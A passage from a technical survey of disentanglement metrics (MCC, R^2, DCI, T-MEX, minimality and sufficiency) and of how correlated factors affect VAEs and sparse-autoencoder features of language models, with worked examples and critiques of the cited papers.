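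Its lowest result was 0.47, for the linear probes that detect bird attributes. Unlike ImageNet classes, several of these attributes can apply to the same photograph, and some, such as the colours of different body parts, probably often occur together. Correlated concepts may therefore have caused some of the wrong rankings. However, the probes were also less accurate than the units trained on the same attributes, for which Pearson correlation reached 0.89.

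## Matching latent dimensions to known factors

Scores are hard to judge when several labels often apply to the same photograph, as with the bird attributes. Synthetic data make this easier because the researcher sets the factors behind every image and decides how strongly they correlate. When the factors are known, researchers can also compute a single score for a whole model instead of one for each dimension.

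### The mean correlation coefficient

The most common score of this kind is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Researchers correlate every latent dimension with every factor and assign each factor a different dimension, choosing the assignment with the highest total absolute correlation. The MCC is the average over the assigned pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|r(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

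Here $z_1, \dots, z_d$ are the factors, $\hat z$ holds the latent dimensions and $\pi$ is the assignment.

Suppose size and position are independent factors. One latent dimension has a correlation of 0.8 with size and 0.6 with position, and another has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1. Starting from the strongest correlation would pair the first dimension with size and give an average of 0.45. The opposite pairing gives 0.65, which is the MCC. The first dimension is therefore matched to position, although it correlates more strongly with size.

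MCC comes from research on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover hidden sources from an unknown mixture. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) credits the score to a 2020 paper by Khemakhem and colleagues. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) had already given a method for time series that achieves the kind of recovery MCC measures, recovering the sources up to a separate transformation of each one.

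An MCC of 1 should mean that each factor has its own dimension, which matches it except for sign, scale and offset. The guarantee from 2016 is weaker because the transformation can be nonlinear. A model that encodes each factor as its cube has separated the factors perfectly, but its MCC is 1 only if computed with Spearman correlations.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors and found that 25 used MCC as the main score and nine used $R^2$. To compute $R^2$, researchers predict each factor from all the latent dimensions together, usually by linear regression, and measure the share of the factor's variance that the prediction explains. If the dimensions are linear mixtures of the factors and the mixing is reversible, $R^2$ is 1. It therefore measures whether a code contains the factors, not whether it separates them. *Towards Identifiable Representations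 under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees one dimension per factor, and $R^2$ where the theory guarantees only that the code contains the factors as a group.

### Entropy applied to a table of importances

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, now known as DCI for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train one predictor per factor on the latent dimensions and record $R_{ij}$, the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$. The disentanglement of a dimension is

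$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(P_i)}{\log K}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

where $K$ is the number of factors. This is entropy-based selectivity again, with factors in place of classes and importances in place of mean activations. The overall score weights each dimension by its share of the total importance, so unused dimensions hardly count. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of the table and measures whether one dimension is enough to predict a factor. Informativeness is the prediction error.

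Disentanglement and completeness differ for a model that encodes the direction of light in two dimensions, as a sine and a cosine, and size in a third. Each dimension helps to predict only one factor, so disentanglement is 1. If the sine and cosine are equally important, completeness is 1 for size but 0.37 for the direction of light. Eastwood and Williams point out that no single dimension with a standard normal distribution can accurately capture a circular factor, so low completeness is not always a defect.

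The scores were tested on computer-generated images of a teapot with five independent factors, two viewing angles and three colour values. One set of predictors used the lasso, a linear regression that favours few nonzero weights. The other used random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit nonlinear relations. The models tested included principal component analysis (PCA) and InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that its latent code can be recovered from its images. Each model had ten latent dimensions.

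| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, random forest | Error, lasso | Error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Changing the predictor raises the plain VAE's disentanglement score by 0.19, which is more than the gap between the VAE and InfoGAN with either predictor. A DCI score therefore means little unless the paper names the predictor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) later used another predictor, gradient boosted trees fitted on 10,000 samples.

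DCI also gives many weak values a large combined weight, which is the weakness that gave filter A a low entropy score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that a dimension should score high if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, and constructs such a case in which DCI gives only 0.6.

Eastwood and Williams also note that a model can sometimes recover the factors only up to an arbitrary rotation. This happens when the data depend on a linear combination of factors whose joint distribution is the same in every direction, as with independent normal factors of equal variance, because the correct axes then can't be determined from the data. Disentanglement and completeness lose their meaning in this case, but informativeness does not.

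### Changing only the correlation between factors

Joshi and colleagues tested these scores without training a model. They drew the factors at random, computed the latent dimensions from them by a fixed formula, and varied the correlation between the factors. Because the formula was fixed, any change in a score came from the data. The tests show how the scores behave, but finding out which mixtures of factors arise in practice requires trained autoencoders.

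When every dimension was a mixture of the factors, MCC rose as the factors became more correlated, reaching values as high as 0.97, even though the mixing had not changed. $R^2$ did not depend on the correlation. DCI disentanglement fell close to zero for almost any mixing of ten factors, so a reversible mixture scored nearly the same as a code with no information.

A three-factor example in the paper's appendix shows why MCC rises. Factor $Z_1$ is independent of the others and has its own dimension. Factors $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ have variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and the other two dimensions both equal $Z_2 + Z_3$. The covariance of the sum with $Z_2$ is $1 + \rho$, and the variance of the sum is $2 + 2\rho$, so their correlation is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. The same holds for $Z_3$, which gives

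$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}\right)$$

The MCC is 0.80 when the factors are uncorrelated, 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9, and 0.48 when it is -0.9. Even 0.80 is too high, because nobody can recover two independent factors from their sum.

As $\rho$ approaches -1, this MCC falls to 1/3. Yet the paper's main proposition about MCC is that it approaches 1 at both extremes. The two results fit together because the proposition concerns reversible mixtures, and two copies of the same sum are not reversible. For the general case, the appendix uses the dimensions $Z_2 + \varepsilon Z_3$ and $\varepsilon Z_2 + Z_3$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1:

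$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\rho^2)}{(1+\varepsilon\rho)^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

| Correlation between the factors | MCC, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | MCC, $\varepsilon = 0.9$ | MCC, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| -0.9 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When $Z_3$ is nearly the opposite of $Z_2$, the dimension $Z_2 + \varepsilon Z_3$ is close to $(1-\varepsilon)Z_2$, so it is strongly correlated with both factors. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the two factors nearly cancel, and the small remainder is almost uncorrelated with either. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the MCC returns to 1 only when the correlation between the factors is very close to -1. Positive correlations are the more common problem, since ten factors cannot all have pairwise correlations below -0.11.

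The high MCC correctly reflects how well the latent dimensions predict the factors, but it isn't evidence that the model has separated them. If two factors correlate at 0.80, as heavy makeup and lipstick do in CelebA, their sum has a correlation of 0.95 with each and predicts both well on similar data.

### Dropped factors and surplus dimensions

Joshi and colleagues also built codes that copied only some of ten independent factors. Their version of MCC averages only over matched pairs, so it stayed at 1 even when the code kept a single factor. The formula above, which divides by the number of factors, would give 0.1. $R^2$ also falls to about 0.1, because the regression cannot predict the nine missing factors.

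The paper contradicts itself about DCI here. One figure and a proof show perfect disentanglement with nine of the ten factors missing, but the caption of another figure describes a steady decline. Differences in how the importances are scaled could explain both. With the lasso, a missing factor gets weights near zero and drops out of the weighted average, so the score stays at 1. Eastwood and Williams's random-forest importances add up to 1 for every factor, whether or not the forest can predict it. A single remaining dimension would therefore have an importance of 1 for all ten factors and a disentanglement of 0.

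A code can leave out a factor without losing information. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a code that contains the current and the resistance already determines the voltage. $R^2$ and DCI remained near 1 when the omitted factor was the cube of one that the code kept. But when the omitted factor depended on two others together, as voltage does, $R^2$ and DCI fell as if information had been lost. MCC stayed at 1 whether or not the omission lost information.

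Surplus dimensions can make MCC too low and DCI too high. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several dimensions, such as a sine and a cosine, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many dimensions as factors to 0.65 with ten times as many. The code still determined every factor, and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. With linear mixtures, DCI rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, although every dimension was still a mixture. Among many random mixtures, some probably lie close to a single factor, and the predictor can rely on those. $R^2$ collapsed for a code with surplus dimensions that combined curved copies of single factors with nonlinear mixtures, even though a summary in the paper calls $R^2$ robust to surplus dimensions.

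### How high noise can score

MCC picks the best matches, so its average is above zero even when the latent dimensions are random noise. The largest of $m$ chance correlations is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations from zero, and one standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, as in the face model. Joshi and colleagues therefore estimate the MCC of noise as roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

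where $m$ is the number of latent dimensions. They also give a rule of thumb that MCC is unreliable when $m/n$ exceeds 0.1. Their formula does not support the rule:

| Latent dimensions | Samples | Dimensions per sample | MCC of noise by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

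The noise score depends far more on the number of samples than on the number of dimensions, which enters only through its logarithm. The ratio of dimensions to samples therefore does not determine the noise score. Five dimensions with 100 samples and 4,096 dimensions with 500 samples both give a noise score of 0.18, although the first ratio is within the limit and the second is 82 times the limit. A ratio of 0.5 can give a noise score of 0.48 or 0.05. This matters for language models, where researchers now apply MCC to features with thousands of dimensions. A noise score of 0.18 would undermine an MCC of 0.25 but not one of 0.9.

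The formula is only approximate, particularly for few dimensions, and the paper reports much higher scores in its simulations. At a ratio of 0.5, it lists an observed MCC of 0.83 beside an estimate of 0.48. That estimate corresponds to ten dimensions and 20 samples, but at that size a single noise correlation reaches 0.83 only about six times in a million. The observed score probably comes from even fewer samples. If so, it is weak evidence about large models.

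The paper's other advice, which is safer, is to compute the same score for random dimensions, with the same numbers of dimensions, factors and samples, and report it beside the real one. $R^2$ stays near zero for noise because researchers measure it on samples they did not use to fit the regression. The same precaution would work for MCC. Researchers could choose the matching and the signs on half the samples and average the signed correlations on the other half, where noise would average zero.

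### When factors cause one another

Factors in real systems often correlate because one influences another. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, argue that MCC and $R^2$ both mislead in this situation. Suppose $Z_2 = aZ_1 + e$, where $e$ is independent noise, and a latent dimension $\hat z$ depends only on $Z_1$. Then

$$R^2(Z_2, \hat z) = \frac{a^2\operatorname{Var}(Z_1)}{a^2\operatorname{Var}(Z_1)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\;R^2(Z_1,\hat z)$$

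If $Z_1$ explains 80 percent of the variance in $Z_2$, a perfect copy of $Z_1$ also has an $R^2$ of 0.8 for $Z_2$. This is the square of the borrowed correlation seen with the facial attributes. Their argument against MCC overstates the problem. They claim that MCC reaches 1 when two dimensions are linear mixtures of two causally related factors, but by the formula of Joshi and colleagues, that happens only in the limit of perfect correlation.

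Yao and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity). The researcher first writes down which factors each latent dimension should depend on. A statistical test then checks whether each dimension is still related to each factor once the values of all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of test results that differ from what the researcher expected, so 0 is best. This resembles partial correlation, but the researcher can choose a test that also detects nonlinear relations.

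In a simulation, one latent dimension was supposed to encode $Z_1$ but not $Z_2$ or $Z_3$. Yao and colleagues compared a fully trained model, a model trained for only 51 steps, and a contaminated version of the trained model, to which they added $0.2Z_2 - 0.1Z_3$.

| Model | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $Z_1$ | $R^2$ for $Z_2$ | $R^2$ for $Z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
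| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The contamination lowered $R^2$ for the factors that Yao and colleagues mixed in, probably because the learned dimension ran in the opposite direction to $Z_1$ and the additions partly cancelled it. Someone who compared only the last two columns would think the contaminated dimension was purer. T-MEX detected both unwanted factors in all 50 simulated datasets. The 0.12 for the trained model is about what chance would produce, since two tests that should find nothing give up to 0.10 false alarms on average at the 5 percent level.

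T-MEX counts unwanted relations without measuring their size. With enough data, a trace of $Z_2$ in a dimension adds as much to the score as a large amount. The contaminated dimension therefore scores worse than the barely trained one, although it is much closer to $Z_1$.

The simulated dimension was meant to correct for $Z_1$ when estimating the effect of one observed variable on another, and the errors in that estimate rose with T-MEX. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 videos from an experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changes how ants groom each other. They trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming and examined those with over 80 percent accuracy. Classifiers whose output still depended on the exposure once the true behaviour was known gave less accurate estimates of the exposure's effect on average ($p = 0.0047$). This $p$-value is weaker evidence than it looks,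 because the classifiers share the same videos and many differ only in their random seed.

The test needs the true value of every relevant factor. It also can't separate nearly identical factors, for the same reason that partial correlation fails on nearly identical labels. The appendix cites a proof that no valid test of this kind can detect every dependence when the factors are continuous.

### Choosing a score

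MCC is a good choice when the factors are independent and each has one dimension. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, its score mostly settled by 100 samples, while DCI and $R^2$ needed about 500. DCI is better for codes that split a factor over several dimensions, because its completeness score measures the split, which would appear as a loss under MCC. $R^2$ is the best check that a code contains the factors at all, provided the predictor can fit the relation between the code and the factors.

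The scores are more useful together. A high $R^2$ with a low MCC suggests that the factors are present but mixed or split, and DCI can help show which. If $R^2$ and MCC are both high and the factors are correlated, the dimensions may be separate copies of the factors or mixtures of them, and telling which requires T-MEX or partial correlations. T-MEX is most useful when a later analysis will use a dimension in place of one variable, because a dimension that also encodes a second variable can bias the result even if it predicts the intended one almost perfectly.

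## Autoencoders trained on data with correlated factors

Correlation between factors in the training data can change what an autoencoder learns, whereas in the tests by Joshi and colleagues it could change only the scores. Träuble, Creager and colleagues tested this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021) by training 4,260 models on images in which they had made one pair of factors correlate.

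### One correlated pair

The images came from three synthetic benchmarks: Shapes3D (a coloured object in a coloured room), dSprites (simple shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). Researchers usually sample every factor in these sets independently. Träuble and colleagues instead drew the values of two factors from

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where both factors are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A smaller σ keeps the two values closer together, so it means a stronger correlation. They used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. For continuous factors, these correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. The strongest setting is therefore close to the 0.80 between heavy makeup and lipstick in CelebA.

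The study covered six kinds of VAE, including beta-VAE, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, each trained with six settings and five random seeds. This gave 180 models for each combination of dataset and correlation strength, or 2,880 across all combinations, each with ten latent dimensions. The other 1,380 models were used to test a remedy.

### Why the objective favours a mixture

The latent dimensions are independent under a VAE's prior. Suppose large objects almost always appear at large viewing angles in the training images, but one latent dimension encodes only size and another only angle. Sampling from the prior then produces many large objects at small angles, which almost never occur in the data. The model assigns probability to these images, leaving less for the images that do occur. Träuble and colleagues prove that when factors are correlated, a model with an independent prior can match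 the data perfectly only if its latent dimensions are entangled.

Their proof implies that even the best disentangled model falls short of the optimal log-likelihood by the mutual information between the factors. For two normally distributed factors with correlation $\rho$, the shortfall is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits per image. This is 0.65 bits at a correlation of 0.77, but only 0.13 at 0.40 and 0.02 at 0.16, so mixing weakly correlated factors improves the log-likelihood only slightly.

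Encoding mixtures of the factors avoids this penalty. If two normal factors have equal variance, their sum and difference are independent however strongly the factors correlate, so one latent dimension can encode the sum and another the difference. Other mixtures would also fit the prior, but Träuble and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Rolinek and colleagues that VAEs tend to align their latent dimensions with principal components. Here the first principal component is the sum and the second is the difference.

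The trained models often encoded two correlated factors in the same latent dimension. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, two dimensions each controlled both size and angle. Raising the one that follows the sum of the two factors makes the object larger and turns the view. Changing the other moves size and angle in opposite directions, usually within the narrow range found in the training images. A dimension that follows the sum correlates strongly with both factors, so naming it after either one would be misleading.

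### Measuring the entanglement of a pair

To measure how much a model mixes two particular factors, Träuble and colleagues used gradient boosted trees to compute a table of importances like the one in DCI. They linked factors to dimensions and removed every link whose importance fell below a threshold. The pairwise entanglement score is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected.

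For example, suppose the importances of two latent dimensions are 0.60 and 0.40 for size, and 0.55 and 0.45 for angle. The first dimension connects the two factors until the threshold passes 0.55, so the score is 0.55. If each factor depended only on its own dimension, the score would be 0. Two factors can also be connected through a third, so a high score does not always mean that they share a dimension.

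The table gives average scores for the correlated pair. The last column gives the median score of the other pairs at σ = 0.2.

| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
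| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is clear in Shapes3D, where all six kinds of VAE showed it. Their average scores for size and angle at σ = 0.2 ranged from 0.28 to 0.48. The increases for dSprites and MPI3D are much smaller. When Träuble and colleagues used mutual information instead of tree importances, the dSprites score rose from 0.14 to 0.34, but the MPI3D score rose only from 0.49 to 0.54. The MPI3D models evidently mixed the arm's two movements even without a correlation, so their score had less room to rise.

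The entangled models still encoded both factors. The best Shapes3D model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had practically no chance of appearing in training. It also placed them in the latent space where extending the existing pattern would put them. Its latent axes were tilted relative to the factors, but a later correction can undo the tilt.

### Why averaged scores missed the damage

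The standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with correlation strength, whether or not the test images had correlated factors. Averaging can hide one entangled pair among the six factors of Shapes3D. If four latent dimensions each encode one factor perfectly and two others depend equally on size and angle, DCI disentanglement is 1 for the first four and $1 - \log 2/\log 6$, or 0.61, for the two mixed ones. The average is 0.87 if all six dimensions are weighted equally. Differences between training settings and random seeds could easily obscure a drop of 0.13.

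If we evaluate only size and angle, the same two dimensions score 0 because each depends equally on both factors. Träuble and colleagues also restricted the scores to the correlated pair. The entanglement was then visible in the DCI score, but the other scores still showed weak trends or none. The BetaVAE score, for example, is a poor test for this problem because a linear mixture of the factors can get a perfect score.

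The mixing can matter even when the average score is good. Träuble and colleagues treated one of the two correlated factors as a protected attribute, such as sex in a hiring decision, and measured how unfair predictions of the other factor were. Unfairness increased with the strength of the correlation.

### Correcting the latent dimensions with a few labels

The first remedy leaves the trained model unchanged. A researcher labels some images with the two correlated factors, uses feature importances from a tree model to find the two latent dimensions that encode them, and fits a regression from those dimensions to the factors. The predicted factors then replace the two dimensions.

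With linear regression and 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score was 0.15 at σ = 0.2 and still 0.10 at σ = 0.4, so most of the benefit came from the first hundred labels.

Linear regression fails if the pair is spread over more than two dimensions or mixed with other factors. It also fails for factors without a natural order, such as colour. For these, Träuble and colleagues used a small neural network and 1,000 labels to lower the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, and from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and angle. They sampled these labelled images with independent factors, so the correction used examples that broke the correlation. Such examples may be hard to find in natural data.

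### Training on pairs of images

The second remedy uses pairs of images that differ in one factor, without labels for what changed. The training method, Ada-GVAE, encodes both images and finds the latent dimension whose distribution differs most between them. It treats this dimension as the one that changed and averages the two encodings in every other dimension, so the images share those values.

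This discourages the mixture of sum and difference. If only the viewing angle changes, both the sum and the difference change, but the method lets only one dimension differ. A dimension that encodes only the angle meets the requirement.

Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models this way on the three Shapes3D variants. Many reached a perfect DCI score regardless of the correlation, and unfairness fell sharply. When the angle changed within a pair, its new value came from the angles usual for an object of that size, so the pairs never broke the correlation. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which some changes could break the correlation, gave similar results.

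The method needs pairs in which most factors stay fixed. Neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm might provide them, but nobody can photograph the same person with only their age or sex changed. The pairs in the experiments also differed in exactly one factor, whereas neighbouring frames in most natural video differ in more than one.

### What later methods changed

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, proposed a remedy that needs neither labels nor paired images. It requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, even if some are rare. For each pair of latent dimensions, the method takes the values from a batch of images and combines every value of one dimension with every value of the other. It then finds the combination farthest from any real image's code, and training reduces that distance.

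The table shows median DCI disentanglement (%) on Shapes3D for a beta-VAE with and without this penalty. The test images had independent factors. The correlated pairs had σ = 0.1, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.94 for continuous factors.

| Training data | Beta-VAE | Beta-VAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One correlated pair | 71.6 | 80.9 |
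| Two correlated pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three correlated pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all others (σ = 0.2) | 38.0 | 63.5 |

One correlated pair of factors did not lower the plain beta-VAE's score, which fits the finding that averages can hide the damage. But on dSprites, one correlated pair lowered the score from 32.2 to 9.5.

The penalty helped in every row, including the first, so its benefit is not specific to correlated data, but it did not prevent the decline. With σ = 0.1, the rarest combinations almost never appear in a batch, and the observed ones form a narrow diagonal strip. Latent dimensions that follow the sum and difference of the two factors turn this strip into something close to a rectangle, which incurs little penalty. This could explain why strong correlations remain difficult.

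*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that parts of different images' codes combine into valid images. On Shapes3D, DCI was 0.84 without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. The paper describes the setting as "0.1 correlation", but 0.1 is the value of σ, and a small σ means strong correlation, so the result is better than that description suggests. With only three random seeds, the small drop could be due to chance.

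Defining the factors remains a theoretical problem when there are no labels. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives the example of positions on a field. If the positions are uniformly distributed, assuming independence favours the usual horizontal and vertical coordinates. If the factors can depend on one another, many other descriptions fit the data equally well, so the factors are not well defined without further constraints. The paper narrows the choice with functional orthogonality, a constraint on how the factors generate the data.

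### Independence once the factor is known

Labels do not solve the problem if training still requires independent latent dimensions. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) showed this with noisy observations of two normally distributed factors with a correlation of 0.8. They fitted three linear models with full labels and measured how much of the factors' variance each explained.

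| Requirement on the latent dimensions | Correlated factors | Uncorrelated factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent once either factor is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With no requirement on the latent dimensions, the model uses the noisy observation of each factor to help predict the other, which stops working when the factors are no longer correlated. Requiring the dimensions to be independent gives worse results because two independent dimensions cannot both match correlated factors. The third requirement lets the dimensions correlate as much as the factors do and removes only the dependence beyond that.

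Funke and colleagues then selected CelebA photographs so that most men smiled and most women did not. An ordinary classifier misjudged 49 percent of the men who were not smiling, while one trained with the third requirement misjudged 25 percent.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, turned a similar idea into a definition. A latent dimension $Z_j$ for factor $Y_i$ should carry no information about the other factors once $Y_i$ is known:

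$$I(Z_j;\, Y_{\text{others}} \mid Y_i) = 0$$

For example, a dimension that encodes only the shape of a fruit still carries information about its colour, since bananas are usually yellow. This definition allows that as long as the dimension carries no further information about colour once the shape is known. The condition is similar to requiring a partial correlation of zero.

Almudévar and Ortega measure two properties. With $X$ for the image,

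$$\text{minimality} = \frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{I(Z_j;X)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{I(Y_i;X)}$$

Minimality is the share of a dimension's information that concerns its factor, so encoding irrelevant details such as shadows lowers it. Sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the dimension captures. A whole model's minimality is the average of each dimension's score for its best factor, and its sufficiency is the average of each factor's score for its best dimension.

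### The synthetic test

Their test uses four factors with five classes each. One parameter, δ, makes the factors independent at 1 and identical at 1/4. Another, α, controls how far each latent dimension mixes them:

$$z'_j = \alpha y_j + \frac{1-\alpha}{3}\sum_{i \neq j} y_i, \qquad z_j = \cos\left(\frac{\pi z'_j}{5}\right)$$

At α = 1, each dimension encodes one factor. At α = 0.7, that factor has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have a weight of 0.1 each. If the first factor is 5 and the others are 1, then $z'_1$ is 3.8. It is also 3.8 if the first factor is 4 and the others add up to 10, so the value of $z'_1$ no longer determines the first factor. If all four factors are identical, however, $z'_1$ equals the first factor for any α.

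Almudévar and Ortega expect a good score to be 1 whenever α is 1, and to rise for a fixed mixture as the factors become more dependent. Only minimality and sufficiency met both expectations. DCI disentanglement and completeness stayed below 1 even for independent factors with no mixing, and hardly changed as the factors became more dependent. The FactorVAE score, modularity, MIG and SAP never reached their maximum when the factors were identical. MIG and SAP cannot reach it in that case, because they measure the gap between the best and second-best dimension, and every dimension then predicts every factor equally well.

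The second expectation is debatable. It asks for the same kind of rise that Joshi and colleagues criticise in MCC. Suppose two yes-or-no factors each apply to half the images, and a latent dimension is their sum:

| Correlation between the factors | Information about the second factor once the first is known (bits) | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
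| 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The dimension is the same mixture in every row. As with MCC, a high value does not show that the factors are separate. Showing that requires scores from test data with independent factors, as in the experiments of Roth and colleagues.

Minimality also has a low maximum for yes-or-no labels. Almudévar and Ortega sort each latent dimension into 20 bins, and a dimension spread evenly over them has 4.32 bits of entropy. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit, so the dimension's minimality cannot exceed 0.23, even if it determines the label.

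They also scored 36 trained encoders on each of three datasets while varying the dependence between factors in the evaluation. Sufficiency was a good indicator of how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from one latent dimension, and it remained so as dependence grew, while the older scores became much less reliable. This partly follows from the definition of sufficiency, which measures how much the best single dimension reveals about a factor. Minimality was the best indicator of whether a dimension stayed unchanged when other factors changed.

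Both scores need labels for the factors, and binning makes them unsuitable as training objectives. Labels can also be too coarse for a definition based on independence given the label. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) considers attributes with hidden subtypes that correlate with other attributes. For example, "glasses" might cover sunglasses, which are more common outdoors, and reading glasses. A dimension that distinguishes the two would still carry information about the setting once the label is known, so enforcing independence would remove information about the type of glasses. The paper therefore conditions on the subtypes as well.

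## Text features under controlled concept correlation

Researchers who interpret an existing language model train only the autoencoder or probe that extracts features from it. Correlations between concepts in the data used to train the autoencoder or probe can distort those features without changing the model. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this distortion in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences whose concepts they controlled. They then tested whether changing a concept's best feature changes only that concept.

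### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a probabilistic grammar and used it to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Each possible label is treated as a yes-or-no concept, giving 11 in total. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

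By default, the four concepts were unrelated. To correlate two values, such as positive sentiment and science, the researchers changed how often sentences with both values appeared in training, using target correlations from 0.1 to 1.0.

The highest target correlations are hard to reconcile with the sampling rule in the paper's appendix. The rule makes positive sentences more common within science but keeps sentiment uniform in the other domains, so a third of the sentences there are positive. Even if every science sentence is positive, the Pearson correlation between science and positive sentiment cannot exceed 0.82, however common science is. If a quarter of the sentences are about science, the limit is 0.58. According to the appendix, the sampling also comes as close as possible to the target, so the researchers may have dropped positive sentences from other domains. If they did not, the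 results labelled 0.9 and 1.0 come from data with weaker correlations.

Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained three kinds of SAE on activations from a middle layer. The SAEs differ in the rule that determines which features are active, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each rule suits a different arrangement of concepts. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. A Top-K SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest features, 128 in this experiment, and suits concepts that differ in direction. SpaDE uses an activation's distance from learned points and can follow less regular shapes. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fourth kind of autoencoder, which learns from differences between sentences, and,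 for comparison, supervised probes, with one linear classifier per concept.

### Choosing on correlated data and testing on balanced data

For each concept, Mueller and colleagues pick the feature with the highest absolute Pearson correlation on the training sentences, where the concepts are correlated. They then measure that feature's correlation with the concept on the test sentences, where the concepts are uncorrelated. Their MCC is the average of these test correlations over all concepts. Unlike the version of MCC that matches every factor to a different dimension, theirs can pick the same feature for two concepts.

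Suppose one feature follows only positive sentiment, with a correlation of 0.8, and another follows only science, with a correlation of 0.7. If the two labels have a correlation of 0.9 in training, the sentiment feature has a correlation of 0.72 with science, so it is chosen over the real science feature. On the training data, this mistake would look like a slight improvement. On the balanced test sentences, the chosen feature has a correlation of zero with science.

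Testing on new sentences also removes the advantage that chance gives a search through thousands of features.

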